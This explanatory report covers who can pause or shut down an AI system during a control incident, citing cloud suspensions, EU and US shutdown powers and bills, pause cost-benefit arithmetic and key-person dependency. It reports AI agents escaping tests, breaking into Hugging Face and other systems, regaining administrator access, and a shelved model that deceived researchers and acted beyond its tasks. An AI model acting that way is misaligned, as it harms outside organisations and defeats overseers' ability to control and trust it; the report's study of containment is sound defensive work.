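Standard contracts give cloud providers wide powers to act on their own. Amazon Web Services' customer agreement has long allowed it to suspend an account as soon as it notifies the customer, if the customer's use poses a security risk to the service or to anyone else. Google's terms have normally given customers 24 hours to correct a breach of its usage rules, but allowed immediate suspension in emergencies.

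Cloud providers can cut off a customer by suspending its account. Google did this by mistake on 19 May 2026 to Railway, a company that hosts software for other businesses. *Google Cloud accused of suspending major customer without any warning* (Hale, 2026) reports that Railway has more than three million users. According to Railway's *Incident Report* (Khanduri and De Arkland, 2026), an automated action hit many accounts at once, and Google contacted none of the customers first. Railway identified the cause at 22:19 UTC and filed an urgent request three minutes later, and Google restored its access at 22:29.

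The outage nevertheless lasted about eight hours. Railway's machines had stopped, its last disks came back at 23:54, and its network took until about 01:30 to recover. Railway also ran customers' software on Amazon's cloud and on its own hardware. That software kept running, but nobody could reach it because the system that directed traffic to it was on Google's cloud. Google had published no explanation when InfoQ (2026) covered the outage. By then, one of Railway's customers had made an emergency move to Microsoft's cloud.

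A cloud provider could therefore probably stop a developer's agents within minutes of deciding to, whereas OpenAI took about five and a half hours from the first alert to begin stopping its tests. But suspending the whole account would also stop any monitoring tools that ran there, and could lock out the people investigating. Data in the machines' memory would probably be lost, even if the disks survived. Suspension also wouldn't stop anything the agents had started elsewhere, just as Railway's software on other clouds kept running.

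Blocking outgoing traffic from the affected machines is usually a better first step than suspending the account, because it protects outsiders and leaves most of the evidence in place. Suspension makes sense if the developer can't be reached or the agents control its administrator accounts. A provider that has wrongly taken a large customer offline will be slow to do so again on a guess, which is another reason for the provider and developer to agree beforehand on the conditions for suspension.

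### What a provider can tell, and to whom

Google Cloud has a detailed procedure for telling customers about data incidents. An incident commander starts the process, and the notice describes what is known and what the customer should do. Google sends it to the people the customer has named as "Essential Contacts". If the customer hasn't named any, Google emails the organisation's administrators, the project's owners or the people who handle billing. A warning about an intruder could therefore reach billing staff outside working hours, and it comes from an address that doesn't accept replies. Google advises customers to set up a group address for their incident responders.

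The haulage firm is in a weaker position because it isn't the provider's customer. Cloud companies generally accept abuse complaints from anyone and can forward them to the customer concerned, but they usually won't identify that customer without its consent or a legal demand. The Carnegie Endowment notes that providers fear damage to their reputation, lost trust and lawsuits if they have to disclose too much. Cyber law may require a provider to report an incident to the authorities, but that doesn't put the haulage firm in touch with the developer.

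A developer could solve much of this by agreeing in its contract that the provider may give the developer's emergency number to anyone who plausibly reports an attack from its machines. The provider wouldn't have to reveal anything about the developer's work, and the firm reporting the attack could speak to someone able to search the agent's logs.

### Should providers identify their largest customers?

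In 2023, Egan and Heim proposed that the US government require computing providers to "know your customer", as banks must. The rules would apply to the handful of customers using about as much computing power as it took to train the largest models of the time. Providers would verify the company, its directors and its owners, ask what the computing was for, and report high-risk customers to the government. They would also watch for customers approaching that threshold, with warnings at 50% and 80% of it. The government could direct a provider to pause or end service to a customer that broke the rules.

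The main aims of Egan and Heim's proposal were to enforce export controls and warn officials of sudden advances in AI. Their suggested checks include the home addresses of key staff but not a phone number that is answered at night. In a footnote, they anticipated a problem of 2026, an AI agent trying to acquire more computing power for itself, and suggested checking that a legitimate legal entity is behind each customer. The July agents would have avoided such a check because they used leaked credentials and an application that required no credentials.

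*Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) developed the idea further, arguing that providers should secure AI systems, keep records for policymakers, verify what customers do and act against those who break rules.

Work on a related US rule began earlier, in January 2021, when President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud providers verify the identity of foreign customers to combat cyberattacks. President Biden's 2023 order on AI told the department to also require reports about foreign customers training powerful models, and the department published a draft rule in January 2024. Trump revoked Biden's order a year later, and the department doesn't appear to have issued a final rule.

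*Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* cites a think tank's judgement that identity checks by cloud providers conflict with privacy rules. Cost is another objection, since American financial institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion on fighting financial crime in 2022. Egan and Heim expected a much smaller burden because few customers would exceed the threshold, and those customers already give similar information to their banks. That seems right for identity checks, but not necessarily for continuous monitoring.

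Trade secrets are harder to protect. A developer's pattern of computing use could show when it is training its next model, and some providers compete with the developers they serve. Egan and Heim would therefore rely on billing data and keep providers away from code and training data. They also warn that customers who care most about secrecy might move to countries with looser rules. Customers could also split a large job among several providers to stay under the threshold. Providers could detect this by sharing information, but competition law may limit what rivals can share. And a developer that owns its data centres has no outside provider to check it, unless the rules also cover companies' own computers.

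The proposal concentrates on the wrong customers for incident response. OpenAI's cloud provider did not need an identity check to know who its customer was, and the accounts that are hard to trace tend to be small or stolen and would fall far below the threshold. For the largest customers, an emergency contact and an agreed procedure for isolating machines would help more than identity checks. Both would cost little and reveal almost nothing about the customers' work.

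## Who can order an AI system to be paused?

A cloud provider could probably cut off a developer's machines within minutes, but it seldom knows enough to justify doing so. The developer's managers know more, and some officials have legal powers of their own. When these people talk about pausing an AI system, they may mean any of four actions.

| Action | What can keep running | Who decides in the company | Who outside can order it | Likely speed |
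|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ending one run | Other runs of the same model | On-call staff, if the company has given them authority | Nobody has a dedicated power | Minutes, with the right tools |
| Withdrawing a model from users | Internal tests and training | Senior executives | The European Commission; the US Commerce Department, indirectly | Hours for the company or Commerce, usually weeks for the Commission |
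| Halting training | Finished copies of the model | The chief executive or a deputy | Nobody in the US has a dedicated power; doubtful in the EU | Hours to days |
| Forbidding release | Everything inside the company | The chief executive or a board committee | The Commission, for the EU market | Days to weeks, but seldom urgent |

The wrong order can leave the danger in place. If an official had ordered OpenAI to withdraw GPT-5.6 Sol from public use on 19 July, customers would have lost the model while the test agents kept running. OpenAI began ending the test runs that day, but did not stop all training of the research model until six days later.

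### What the companies' own rules say

Large developers publish safety frameworks, which set out who assesses a model's risks and who makes the final decision. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or someone they designate makes that decision. An internal group of experts advises, and a safety committee of the board oversees the process. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, Delaware's attorney general obtained a commitment that this committee could halt a release even if the framework permitted the release.

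Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has left decisions about pausing to the chief executive and an officer in charge of the policy, while Google DeepMind's framework refers them to internal governance bodies. In February 2026 Anthropic withdrew a promise to stop training whenever its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities, partly because it thought a pause by one company would achieve little if its rivals carried on.

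All this works for a decision that can wait for a meeting. An engineer who sees an agent scanning the network at 3 a.m. needs a simpler rule. Under OpenAI's new rule, for example, a severe alert leads to a pause unless someone can quickly show that the alert is false.

California's SB 53 gives the frameworks some legal force, because the state can seek up to $1 million from a large developer that violates its own framework. A company that promises to pause at a certain level of danger could therefore be penalized for failing to do so. This creates a poor incentive, because companies can avoid that risk by not making the promise.

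### The release that OpenAI cancelled

OpenAI confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). The model had failed to follow instructions in internal tests, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the scope of its tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

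This decision had a commercial cost, since OpenAI had planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October and expected it to be much better at working without human help. But it was easier than withdrawing a model already in use, because no customer had built anything on GPT-6.1 Astra and OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra and two other models that same month.

Cancelling a release also does little to stop models escaping from tests. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face. When an unreleased model deceives its testers, it is more urgent to establish which staff can still run it, and with what tools.

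### Brussels can withdraw a model, but not tonight

Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act against developers of general-purpose models. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, sets out the powers, which run roughly in this order:

1. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand documents and information.
2. Under Article 92, it can evaluate the model, or have others do so, and demand access for that purpose.
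3. Before ordering anything, it usually holds a "structured dialogue", in which the developer can offer commitments that the Commission then makes binding.
4. Under Article 93, it can order the developer to comply with the Act, reduce a risk, restrict the model's availability in the EU, or withdraw or recall it.
5. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer that disobeys, gives misleading answers or refuses access to the model.

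The Act sets no overall timetable. It applies a rule from EU product law that normally gives a company at least ten working days to respond before an authority imposes a measure. If the Commission had held these powers on Monday 20 July and started that period at once, the period would have run until 3 August. The Commission can skip the wait in an emergency, but it would still need evidence. It can order a company to reduce a model's risks only after an evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concern.

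Its capacity is also limited. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). By 10 September, ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which should make a later evaluation quicker.

The day after that, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier told reporters that "we can also restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. Cornelißen considers a recall unlikely but no longer unthinkable. That seems right, though a recall would come long after the first hours of an incident. A recall would also apply to a model on the EU market, so it probably couldn't stop a developer from testing an unreleased model in California.

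### The American states, and a shutdown duty that never took effect

The frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois require developers to make reports and publish frameworks, but don't let an official order a developer to stop a model. New York's legislature originally passed a ban on deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final amendments removed it. A state attorney general could still ask a court for an injunction under a more general law, such as a consumer protection statute, but would first have to prove that the developer violated it.

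California came closest to a shutdown rule with SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. Before training a very large model, a developer would have had to build the ability to shut it down fully and promptly, including its training and any copies the developer controlled. The developer would also have had to write down the conditions for a shutdown and consider whether it might disrupt critical infrastructure. The bill put a similar duty on companies renting out large computing clusters. It gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly, though the attorney general could have gone to court. Newsom objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost without considering whether people used them in high-risk settings.

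The duty to be able to stop a system now looks like the most useful part. In July 2026, OpenAI was willing to stop its research model but took ten days to find the last copy it reported shutting down.

### The evening two models disappeared

The US government has already caused one developer to withdraw its models within hours, without any law written for the purpose. On Friday 12 June 2026, at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time, Anthropic received an export control directive suspending all foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The company disabled both models for every customer because it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The Commerce Department lifted the controls later that month.

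According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. Anthropic believed the concern was about a method Amazon researchers had found for bypassing Fable 5's safeguards. It reviewed a demonstration and saw only a few minor, already known software flaws, of a kind that other public models could find without a bypass. Anthropic had an interest in playing the matter down, but outsiders couldn't judge who was right without the government's reasons.

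The directive was a clumsy way to pause a model. American users lost access as a side effect, so a company with better identity checks could have kept serving them. The directive also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, and a similar order during a control incident could lock out some of the engineers trying to work out what the model had done.

### Two bills and a leaked draft

Two bills before the House of Representatives would give the government a dedicated emergency power. Anthropic has circulated a third text, which Politico published on 16 October.

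| | AI Kill Switch Act | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Secretary of Homeland Security, through CISA | Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| Trigger | An incident has occurred, such as a loss of control, ten deaths or $100 million in damage | Imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | Imminent risk on about the same scale |
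| What the order can stop | Operation of a model and access to it | Development, release and internal use | Release or use |
| How the developer can object | Petition within 48 hours, then a federal appeals court | Fast administrative hearing, then a federal court | In court, before any order |

Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. The text is dated 13 July, before anyone had disclosed the break-in. The bill would require the largest developers to maintain the ability to stop a model from answering requests, cut off users and shut the model down. CISA would write the detailed rules and have to consider milder measures, such as slowing a model or moving the services that depend on it to a backup.

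Under the bill, a company that receives an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, warn users and confirm that it had complied. The government would then verify compliance, by on-site inspection if necessary. A petition from the company would not suspend the order, and disobeying it could cost the company $20 million a day. The bill sets no expiry date for an order and no conditions for lifting one.

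The bill might also not have covered the incident that made it topical. It excludes events during "structured testing", and applies to companies that offer a model to others and earn at least $500 million a year from it. OpenAI could have argued that its agents were in a test and that nobody outside the company could use the research model. The government could have replied that the bill defines red-teaming, one kind of testing, as happening in a controlled environment. A legal dispute over what counts as a test could delay the response in the first hours.

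The FRONTIER Act avoids that problem because it covers internal use. An order could be limited to particular people, purposes or channels of access (US House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026)), so the Commerce Department could stop internal hacking tests without affecting public products. According to Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026), Commerce could issue a provisional order on a preliminary determination, and skip advance notice if the danger was too imminent. That order would expire after 45 days. A final order would need a written finding. It would last 90 days, and renewing it would require a new finding. At a hearing, the government would have to justify the order.

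The bill's weakness is its high threshold, since on 19 July nobody could have shown that OpenAI's agents were about to kill 50 people or destroy a billion dollars' worth of property. The bill would also make its procedure the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk, which could rule out some future uses of export controls. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists no action on the bill since 23 July, when the House referred it to two committees.

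Anthropic's draft bill would make it harder to get a model stopped. Independent evaluators who found an imminent danger would have to tell the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). Commerce would then have to persuade a judge to block the model. Hashim (2026) explains in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, points out that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model running.

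Calvin's objection is hard to answer, because a test that counts only one side's costs will tend to favour that side. The draft would also stop state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds, so he thinks it could make a suspension order harder to get than it is today. Hashim does consider the draft better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and containment failures. After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording that overrides state law. He also wrote that the draft left out some things the company would like to see in law (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

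### Emergency directives to federal agencies

CISA already gives orders that take effect within a day, though only to federal civilian agencies. On the night of 13 December 2020, after news of the SolarWinds break-ins, it told agencies to disconnect or power down the affected products, and to report by noon the next day. In January 2024 it gave them about 48 hours to disconnect certain Ivanti remote-access products.

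CISA could use the same power to make agencies stop using an AI model, but it could not order the developer to switch the model off. A hospital or a haulage company could ignore CISA's directives, though many private organisations treat them as good advice. According to Tech Jack Solutions' *AI Regulation News*, Senator Mark Warner introduced a bill in June 2026 to extend one of these directives, on urgent software repairs, to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors.

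The directives work quickly partly because the government is giving orders about its own computers. It knows what it will lose by disconnecting them, and nobody has to prove that the manufacturer did anything wrong.

### When a pause is worth its cost

Whoever has the authority to pause the system still has to decide whether to use it. Let C be the loss caused by pausing for an hour, H the harm done in an hour if the system is out of control and keeps running, and p the probability that it is out of control. On average, an hour's pause prevents p × H of harm, so pausing is worthwhile when p × H is greater than C, which means when p is greater than C/H.

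This example uses invented numbers. An alert suggests that a developer's agents have got into the haulage firm's server. Pausing them would cost $40,000 an hour in idle machines and delayed work. If the alert is right, the agents are doing $500,000 of damage an hour. C/H is then 0.08, so the developer should pause them if the chance of a real escape is above 8%. The engineer on duty puts the chance at 20%, so she should pause them even though she thinks the alert is probably false.

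Stopping and restarting can also have a fixed cost. If that cost is $100,000 and the engineer needs two hours to check the alert, the pause costs $180,000 in total and could prevent $1 million of damage. The break-even probability rises to 18%, and her decision becomes close.

The risk of irreversible harm also lowers the break-even probability. Suppose, for example, that escaped agents would have a 1% chance each hour of copying the model's weights to a place where nobody could recover them, at a loss of $200 million. That would add $2 million an hour to H and, leaving out the fixed cost, lower the break-even probability to 1.6%. A pause can be undone an hour later if the alert is false, which is another reason to stop first and investigate afterwards.

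If 30 hospitals used the same model to sort emergency patients, the cost of stopping it suddenly (C) would rise to $600,000 an hour, including the cost of delayed treatment.

| Situation | Cost of pausing, per hour | Harm prevented per hour if the escape is real | Pause if the chance of escape is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal agents only | $40,000 | $500,000 | 8% |
| Weights could also leak | $40,000 | $2.5 million | 1.6% |
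| Hospitals depend on the model, full stop | $600,000 | $500,000 | Never |
| Hospitals depend on it and weights could leak, full stop | $600,000 | $2.5 million | 24% |
| Hospitals move to an older model and everything else stops | $60,000 | $450,000 | 13% |

When hospitals are involved, a full stop can do more harm than the agents, and some of that harm is also irreversible, because a patient who waits too long may die. A partial stop does much better. If it prevents 90% of the damage in the third row, as assumed in the last row, it is clearly worth doing at the engineer's 20%. But a partial stop is possible only if somebody has prepared the older model and knows which accounts belong to hospitals.

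Nobody will know these figures precisely during an incident, and putting a dollar value on deaths is crude. But a company can estimate C for each of its systems in advance, so the engineer has less to guess when one happens.

### Should a government be able to stop a model within hours?

The calculation also shows why a developer might wait too long, since most of H falls on other people. If the developer expects to pay for only a tenth of the haulage firm's losses, its break-even probability is 80%, compared with 8% when everyone's losses are counted. In June, OpenAI's staff let their test continue after seeing much of what was wrong. An official who had heard from victims would have had less reason to protect the test.

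Supporters of the Kill Switch Act add that existing law doesn't guarantee that companies can stop their own systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, in a statement from Rep. Lieu's office, compared shutdown controls to a car's brakes and predicted that developers who had them would sell more. The ability to stop a system may well help sales, but it's less clear that a government's power to use that ability would.

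Officials have the opposite incentive from developers, since they don't bear the losses from a pause. They also know less, because in the first hours only the developer can read the agents' logs, and an agency might have to decide based on one phone call from a victim. The June directive came without specific reasons, and even Hashim, who wants stronger regulation than Anthropic proposed, describes the company as the target of a "capricious executive branch". A government could use fast pause orders to punish a company it dislikes, and security teams relying on the model would lose it during their own emergencies.

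The case for a power to stop an identified test or a group of agents for a few days is fairly strong, because a mistake would do little harm and the developer could correct it quickly. Withdrawing a model from millions of users on a preliminary finding needs much better evidence. The FRONTIER Act would allow an order narrow enough for either case, but 45 days is a long time for a provisional decision based on early facts. Anthropic's draft would have a judge hear both sides first, which would protect companies from arbitrary orders but would probably take too long to stop an escape in progress. None of these powers would help if the government learned of the incident only when it was made public.

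### Before anyone restarts it

In early July, OpenAI's responders closed the hole they knew about, and the agents soon found another. Before a restart, someone should also test the repaired environment with attacks the agents haven't tried.

The team needs to know that it has found every running copy and replaced every password the agents could have read. It should ask the affected organisations whether the activity has stopped on their systems, since an agent may have left something running there. It should also set off a test alert to see whether someone with authority to end the run answers. The first new run can then be small, with few tools and a person watching. A manager whose launch date depends on the test shouldn't be the only one to approve it.

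A company that a government has ordered to pause a system needs to know what would end the pause. The FRONTIER Act would require each order to state its conditions, and the Secretary would have to lift the order once the company met them or the danger passed. CISA set a similar condition in 2020, when it barred agencies from reconnecting the affected SolarWinds machines until it told them to rebuild the systems. The June letter to Anthropic didn't describe the problem in any detail, so the company had to guess what to fix.

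### Weights that anyone can download

Any pause depends on someone controlling the computers that run the model. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone with suitable hardware can keep a copy and run it without contacting the developer. When Hugging Face's investigators ran the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, its developer could not have switched it off. This helped the investigators, but it would also help a criminal running the model.

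The developer or a hosting site can take down the download page for an open-weight model, which may slow the spread a little. The developer can publish a safer version but can't make anyone install it. Some users will remove whatever safeguards the original had. The European Commission could order a recall, and law-abiding companies in the EU would probably delete their copies, but copies elsewhere would keep working. Stolen weights present the same problem.

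The American shutdown proposals seem to allow for the fact that a developer can't shut down copies of a model that other people run. SB 1047 applied its shutdown duty only to copies under the developer's control, and the Kill Switch Act covers companies that offer a model through a hosted service or something similar. For an open-weight model, then, the decision that matters is the one made before release. If a copy running in the cloud later attacks the haulage firm, responders can ask the cloud provider to cut off the machine it runs on, but if the copy runs on a computer in someone's home, they first have to find that computer.

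## What happens when only a few people know how the system works?

An order to pause a model has no effect until it reaches someone who knows where the model is running. At a frontier developer, only a handful of people may know this. Key-person dependency means relying on one or a few people whose knowledge nobody has written down or shared.

OpenAI reports that only a small number of its staff used the research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face, which means few people could remember every place it had run. The company doesn't say whether any of those staff were on call in July 2026, or whether responders had trouble reaching them, so outsiders can't tell how much this delayed the response.

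| What responders need to know | Who probably knows | What can go wrong without them |
|---|---|---|
| Which checkpoints exist | The researchers who trained the model | One version keeps running after the others stop |
| Where each one is running | Whoever started the jobs | Responders stop the wrong machines, or all of them |
| Which safeguards are off | Whoever set up the test | Responders underestimate what the agents can do |
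| How to stop a run safely | The engineers who built the test system | Evidence disappears, or something the agents started survives |

Responders may not even know how many models are involved. A training run saves checkpoints, and researchers train new variants from them. On 19 July, agents running on a third internal OpenAI model, from the same family as the forthcoming Astra, regained administrator access to the package server using material that earlier agents had left there. An expert on the two models that attacked Hugging Face might not have thought to look for this one.

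In OpenAI's research environment, some jobs were also meant to have no internet access, while others could browse or download software within limits. A responder who saw an agent open a webpage couldn't tell from that alone whether it was allowed, but the person who set up the test could probably have told them in a minute.

### The warning before Three Mile Island

At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, pumps in the cooling system stopped at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve opened to relieve the pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. A light on the control panel showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. Another instrument seemed to show that the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core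 melted.

In September 1977, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators had also cut back the cooling. That reactor was running at low power and was not damaged. A senior engineer at Babcock & Wilcox, which supplied both reactors, then warned colleagues that the same mistake could cause a very serious accident in other conditions, and urged the company to give operators clear instructions.

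He wrote that memo 13 months before the accident at Three Mile Island. The presidential commission that investigated the accident, led by John Kemeny, found that the memo hadn't resulted in any new instructions. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power company, had raised a related concern, which didn't reach the operators either.

The engineer had written down what he knew, as advice on key-person dependency usually recommends. His memo stalled inside Babcock & Wilcox and never reached the operators who needed it. OpenAI had a similar failure in July 2026, when the leaders of its response didn't know about a message board that its on-call staff had already found.

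The plant and the people who could help also had trouble reaching each other by phone. The plant's first call to the regional office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission went to an answering service because the office hadn't opened yet. Engineers at Babcock & Wilcox, in Virginia, struggled to get through to the control room. Two days later the regulator's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, said that he and the state's governor were "like a couple of blind men staggering around making decisions".

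The operators stopped the leak at 6:22 a.m. by closing a backup valve. One of them testified that a supervisor arriving for the next shift suggested it, although the commission also heard another account. If he was right, the idea came from someone who hadn't spent two hours believing the first explanation of the problem. That is a reason to call a second expert early, even when one is already working on the problem.

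### When the repair tools fail too

In Facebook's outage of 4 October 2021, by contrast, the company had people who could fix the fault, but they couldn't get to it. Facebook (2021) explains that a command issued during routine maintenance disconnected its data centres from one another. An auditing tool should have blocked the command, but a bug let it through. The servers that direct the rest of the internet to Facebook then withdrew from the network, as they were designed to do when they lost contact with the data centres.

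Engineers couldn't connect to the data centres remotely because both the network and their backup connection were down. Many of the internal tools they would normally have used to investigate relied on the address system that had just failed. According to Communications of the ACM, staff also couldn't log on to the company's work and communication tools. The outage began at about 11:39 a.m. Eastern time and lasted until the evening.

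Facebook had to send engineers to the buildings, which it had deliberately made hard to enter. The equipment inside was also designed to be hard to alter. Santosh Janardhan, who ran the company's infrastructure, thought better security on ordinary days was worth the delay.

That was a reasonable view of an outage, where a slow repair mainly prolongs the loss of service. It's less convincing for an AI control incident, because an agent can keep doing damage while engineers wait to get in. An AI company could also lock itself out while responding properly. If its list of running models is stored on the cluster that responders need to disconnect, disconnecting the cluster will cut off their access to the list.

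### How many developers can a project lose?

Programmers measure key-person dependency by a project's "truck factor", the number of developers who would have to be hit by a truck, or quit, before the project was in serious trouble. In 1994 a member of the mailing list for Python, now one of the most widely used programming languages, posted an imaginary announcement that its creator, Guido van Rossum, had died. The poster had just left a meeting where people objected to using Python because it depended so heavily on one man.

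Avelino, Passos and colleagues (2016), in *A Novel Approach for Estimating Truck Factors*, worked out a way to estimate the number from a project's history of changes. They first scored how well each developer probably knew each file:

score = 3.293 + 1.098 × FA + 0.164 × DL − 0.321 × ln(1 + AC)

FA is 1 if the developer created the file and 0 otherwise. DL is the number of changes the developer made to it, and AC is the number other people made.

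Suppose Ana created a file and changed it 10 times, Ben changed it 20 times and Carl changed it twice. Ana scores 5.02, Ben 5.75 and Carl 2.52. A developer counts as an author if their score is at least 3.293 and more than three quarters of the file's highest score, so only Ana and Ben qualify.

The method then repeatedly removes the developer who is an author of the most files, until fewer than half of the project's files still have an author. In a project of 100 files, if 55 still have an author after Ana leaves and only 30 do after Ben leaves too, the truck factor is two.

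Avelino and colleagues applied this method to 133 popular GitHub projects and found a truck factor of one or two in 65% of them. They then surveyed developers from 67 of the projects. In 84% of the valid answers, developers at least partly agreed that the method had identified the main authors, but only 53% of the answers were positive or partly positive about the truck factor itself. The method therefore seems better at finding the key people than at predicting what would happen without them.

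A project with many contributors can still depend on a few people. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Macs, had more than 5,000 developers and at first appeared to have a truck factor of 250. But most of those developers had contributed installation recipes, and when Avelino and colleagues excluded the recipes, the truck factor fell to two. Similarly, hundreds of researchers at an AI company might run tests on a system while only two engineers understand the part that stops those tests.

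We can't infer the truck factor of any frontier developer from this study, and private companies may share knowledge in ways that a history of code changes doesn't record. The study also measures who could maintain a project over the coming months, but in the first hours of an incident, even a temporary absence, such as an expert being asleep, is as much of a problem as a resignation.

AI-written code makes the estimate less reliable. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) adapts the method to study this effect. If an agent writes a file and an engineer submits it after a quick look, an estimate based on the commit history counts her as someone who knows the file. She may not, so the file's real truck factor could be zero.

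### An incident commander who doesn't investigate

Dividing the work can take pressure off the engineer who is reading the logs. An incident commander sets priorities and makes decisions, a technical lead runs the investigation and containment, and a communications lead deals with everyone else. Firefighters in California developed this kind of command system in the 1970s, and technology companies later adapted it.

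At Cloud.gov, a US government service that hosts software for federal agencies, the first team member to respond to an incident becomes the commander, according to its *Security Incident Response Guide*. The commander's job is to coordinate the response, not necessarily to investigate. The team strongly recommends a separate note-taker. To hand over, the commander briefs a replacement, who confirms the change and announces it. The old commander stays for another 15 to 20 minutes.

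The guide is inconsistent about when people should rest. One passage advises changing the people in key roles every six hours, and another recommends shifts of no more than about three hours. Either would be hard for a company where only one person knows the model, since nobody could relieve her.

The rules on authority are more useful to an AI company. In the most serious incidents, cloud.gov's responders need no permission to contain the problem, even if that means taking the whole service down. In a medium-severity incident, they should consult the team's leaders, but can act alone if they can't reach them within an hour. Under these rules, an engineer in the haulage case would wait at most an hour for the head of security, who is on a plane.

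However, a commander can't make up for missing knowledge. If nobody on the call knows that a second copy of the model is running, good coordination will only help the team stop the first copy sooner. A small testing firm also may not have three people awake to fill the three roles.

### Writing the plan before the first run

In-Q-Tel, a non-profit that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, recommends preparing a short-term containment plan for every AI system. In *AI Incident Response Guidebook*, Brennen (2026) explains that finding out why an AI system went wrong can take weeks, so staff need to know what to do with it in the meantime. Her list of topics for a company's response policy includes who makes decisions, how to reproduce the fault, how to preserve evidence, and when to watch a system instead of stopping it.

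In a 2021 study of 169 publicly reported AI incidents, In-Q-Tel found that 95% were unintentional, meaning no attacker was involved. Incidents that reach the press aren't a fair sample, but the figure is a good reason not to begin every plan with a search for an intruder.

Brennen wants the plan in place before deployment. That would often have been too late for the incidents of 2026, because OpenAI never deployed its research model. A better rule would require a plan before anyone first runs a model with tools. One page could be enough to list two people who know the model, the command that stops it, anything that command leaves running, and the evidence to copy before using it.

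Cloud.gov's guide has a good example of an instruction a tired person can follow: leave a compromised machine on, but block all traffic to and from it until specialists have examined it.

A written plan goes out of date as soon as somebody moves the model or gives it a new tool. An inventory of running models can help if software compiles it from the machines instead of relying on researchers to fill in a form. It would still miss a copy on another company's cloud, or one that somebody started outside the normal system. After the July incident, OpenAI moved the affected checkpoints to restricted storage and removed the available copies from their original locations. Keeping checkpoints in fewer locations should make the next inventory more reliable.

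Both documents also need to be stored outside the systems they describe. A printed copy is crude and will be a few days out of date, but responders could have read one during Facebook's outage.

### Deputies who have done it themselves

Naming a deputy is easy, but it may achieve almost nothing if the deputy hasn't practiced. She needs to have stopped a run herself while the expert watched and said nothing. Rotating engineers through the on-call team gives more people that experience, but it takes time from research, and an engineer who spends one week in ten on a system will know it less well than the person who built it.

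Each extra deputy helps much less than the one before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each person who knows a model has a 60% chance of answering the phone at 3 a.m. The company then has an 84% chance of reaching somebody if two people know the model, and a 99% chance if five do.

That calculation assumes that the five people are unavailable for unrelated reasons. If they all go to the same conference, or their phones all depend on the company's network, five people may be no easier to reach than one. Deputies in another city or time zone therefore help more than extra deputies in the same office.

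### What CISA's exercises tested

In a tabletop exercise, a group talks through an imaginary incident. CISA held two on AI in 2024. In the first, a four-hour session, more than 50 experts worked through how their organisations would share information and respond together to a cyber incident involving an AI-enabled system. The second tested a draft of CISA's collaboration playbook with AI companies and critical infrastructure operators that were adopting AI.

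The exercises were meant to examine how companies would handle an incident with several stages, what information they could share, and where their plans and the government's needed work, according to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*. Tech Newsday's *Big tech firms and US government join together for first AI attack* reports that the first exercise helped CISA identify the right people to contact in the private sector. That is useful, given how much time Services Australia and OpenAI lost over an inbox. But the public material consists mostly of aims and scenarios, without response times or a list of what went wrong, so it can't show whether any of the companies could have found and stopped a model.

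Other exercises have concentrated on political leaders. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a scenario where criminals used FlowGPT, a fictional government-backed model, for cyberattacks. RAND, a research organisation, has run similar exercises that simulate a meeting of top US national security officials. These exercises are good practice for choosing between options that somebody else has prepared, but ministers will still depend on an engineer to tell them whether the model has stopped.

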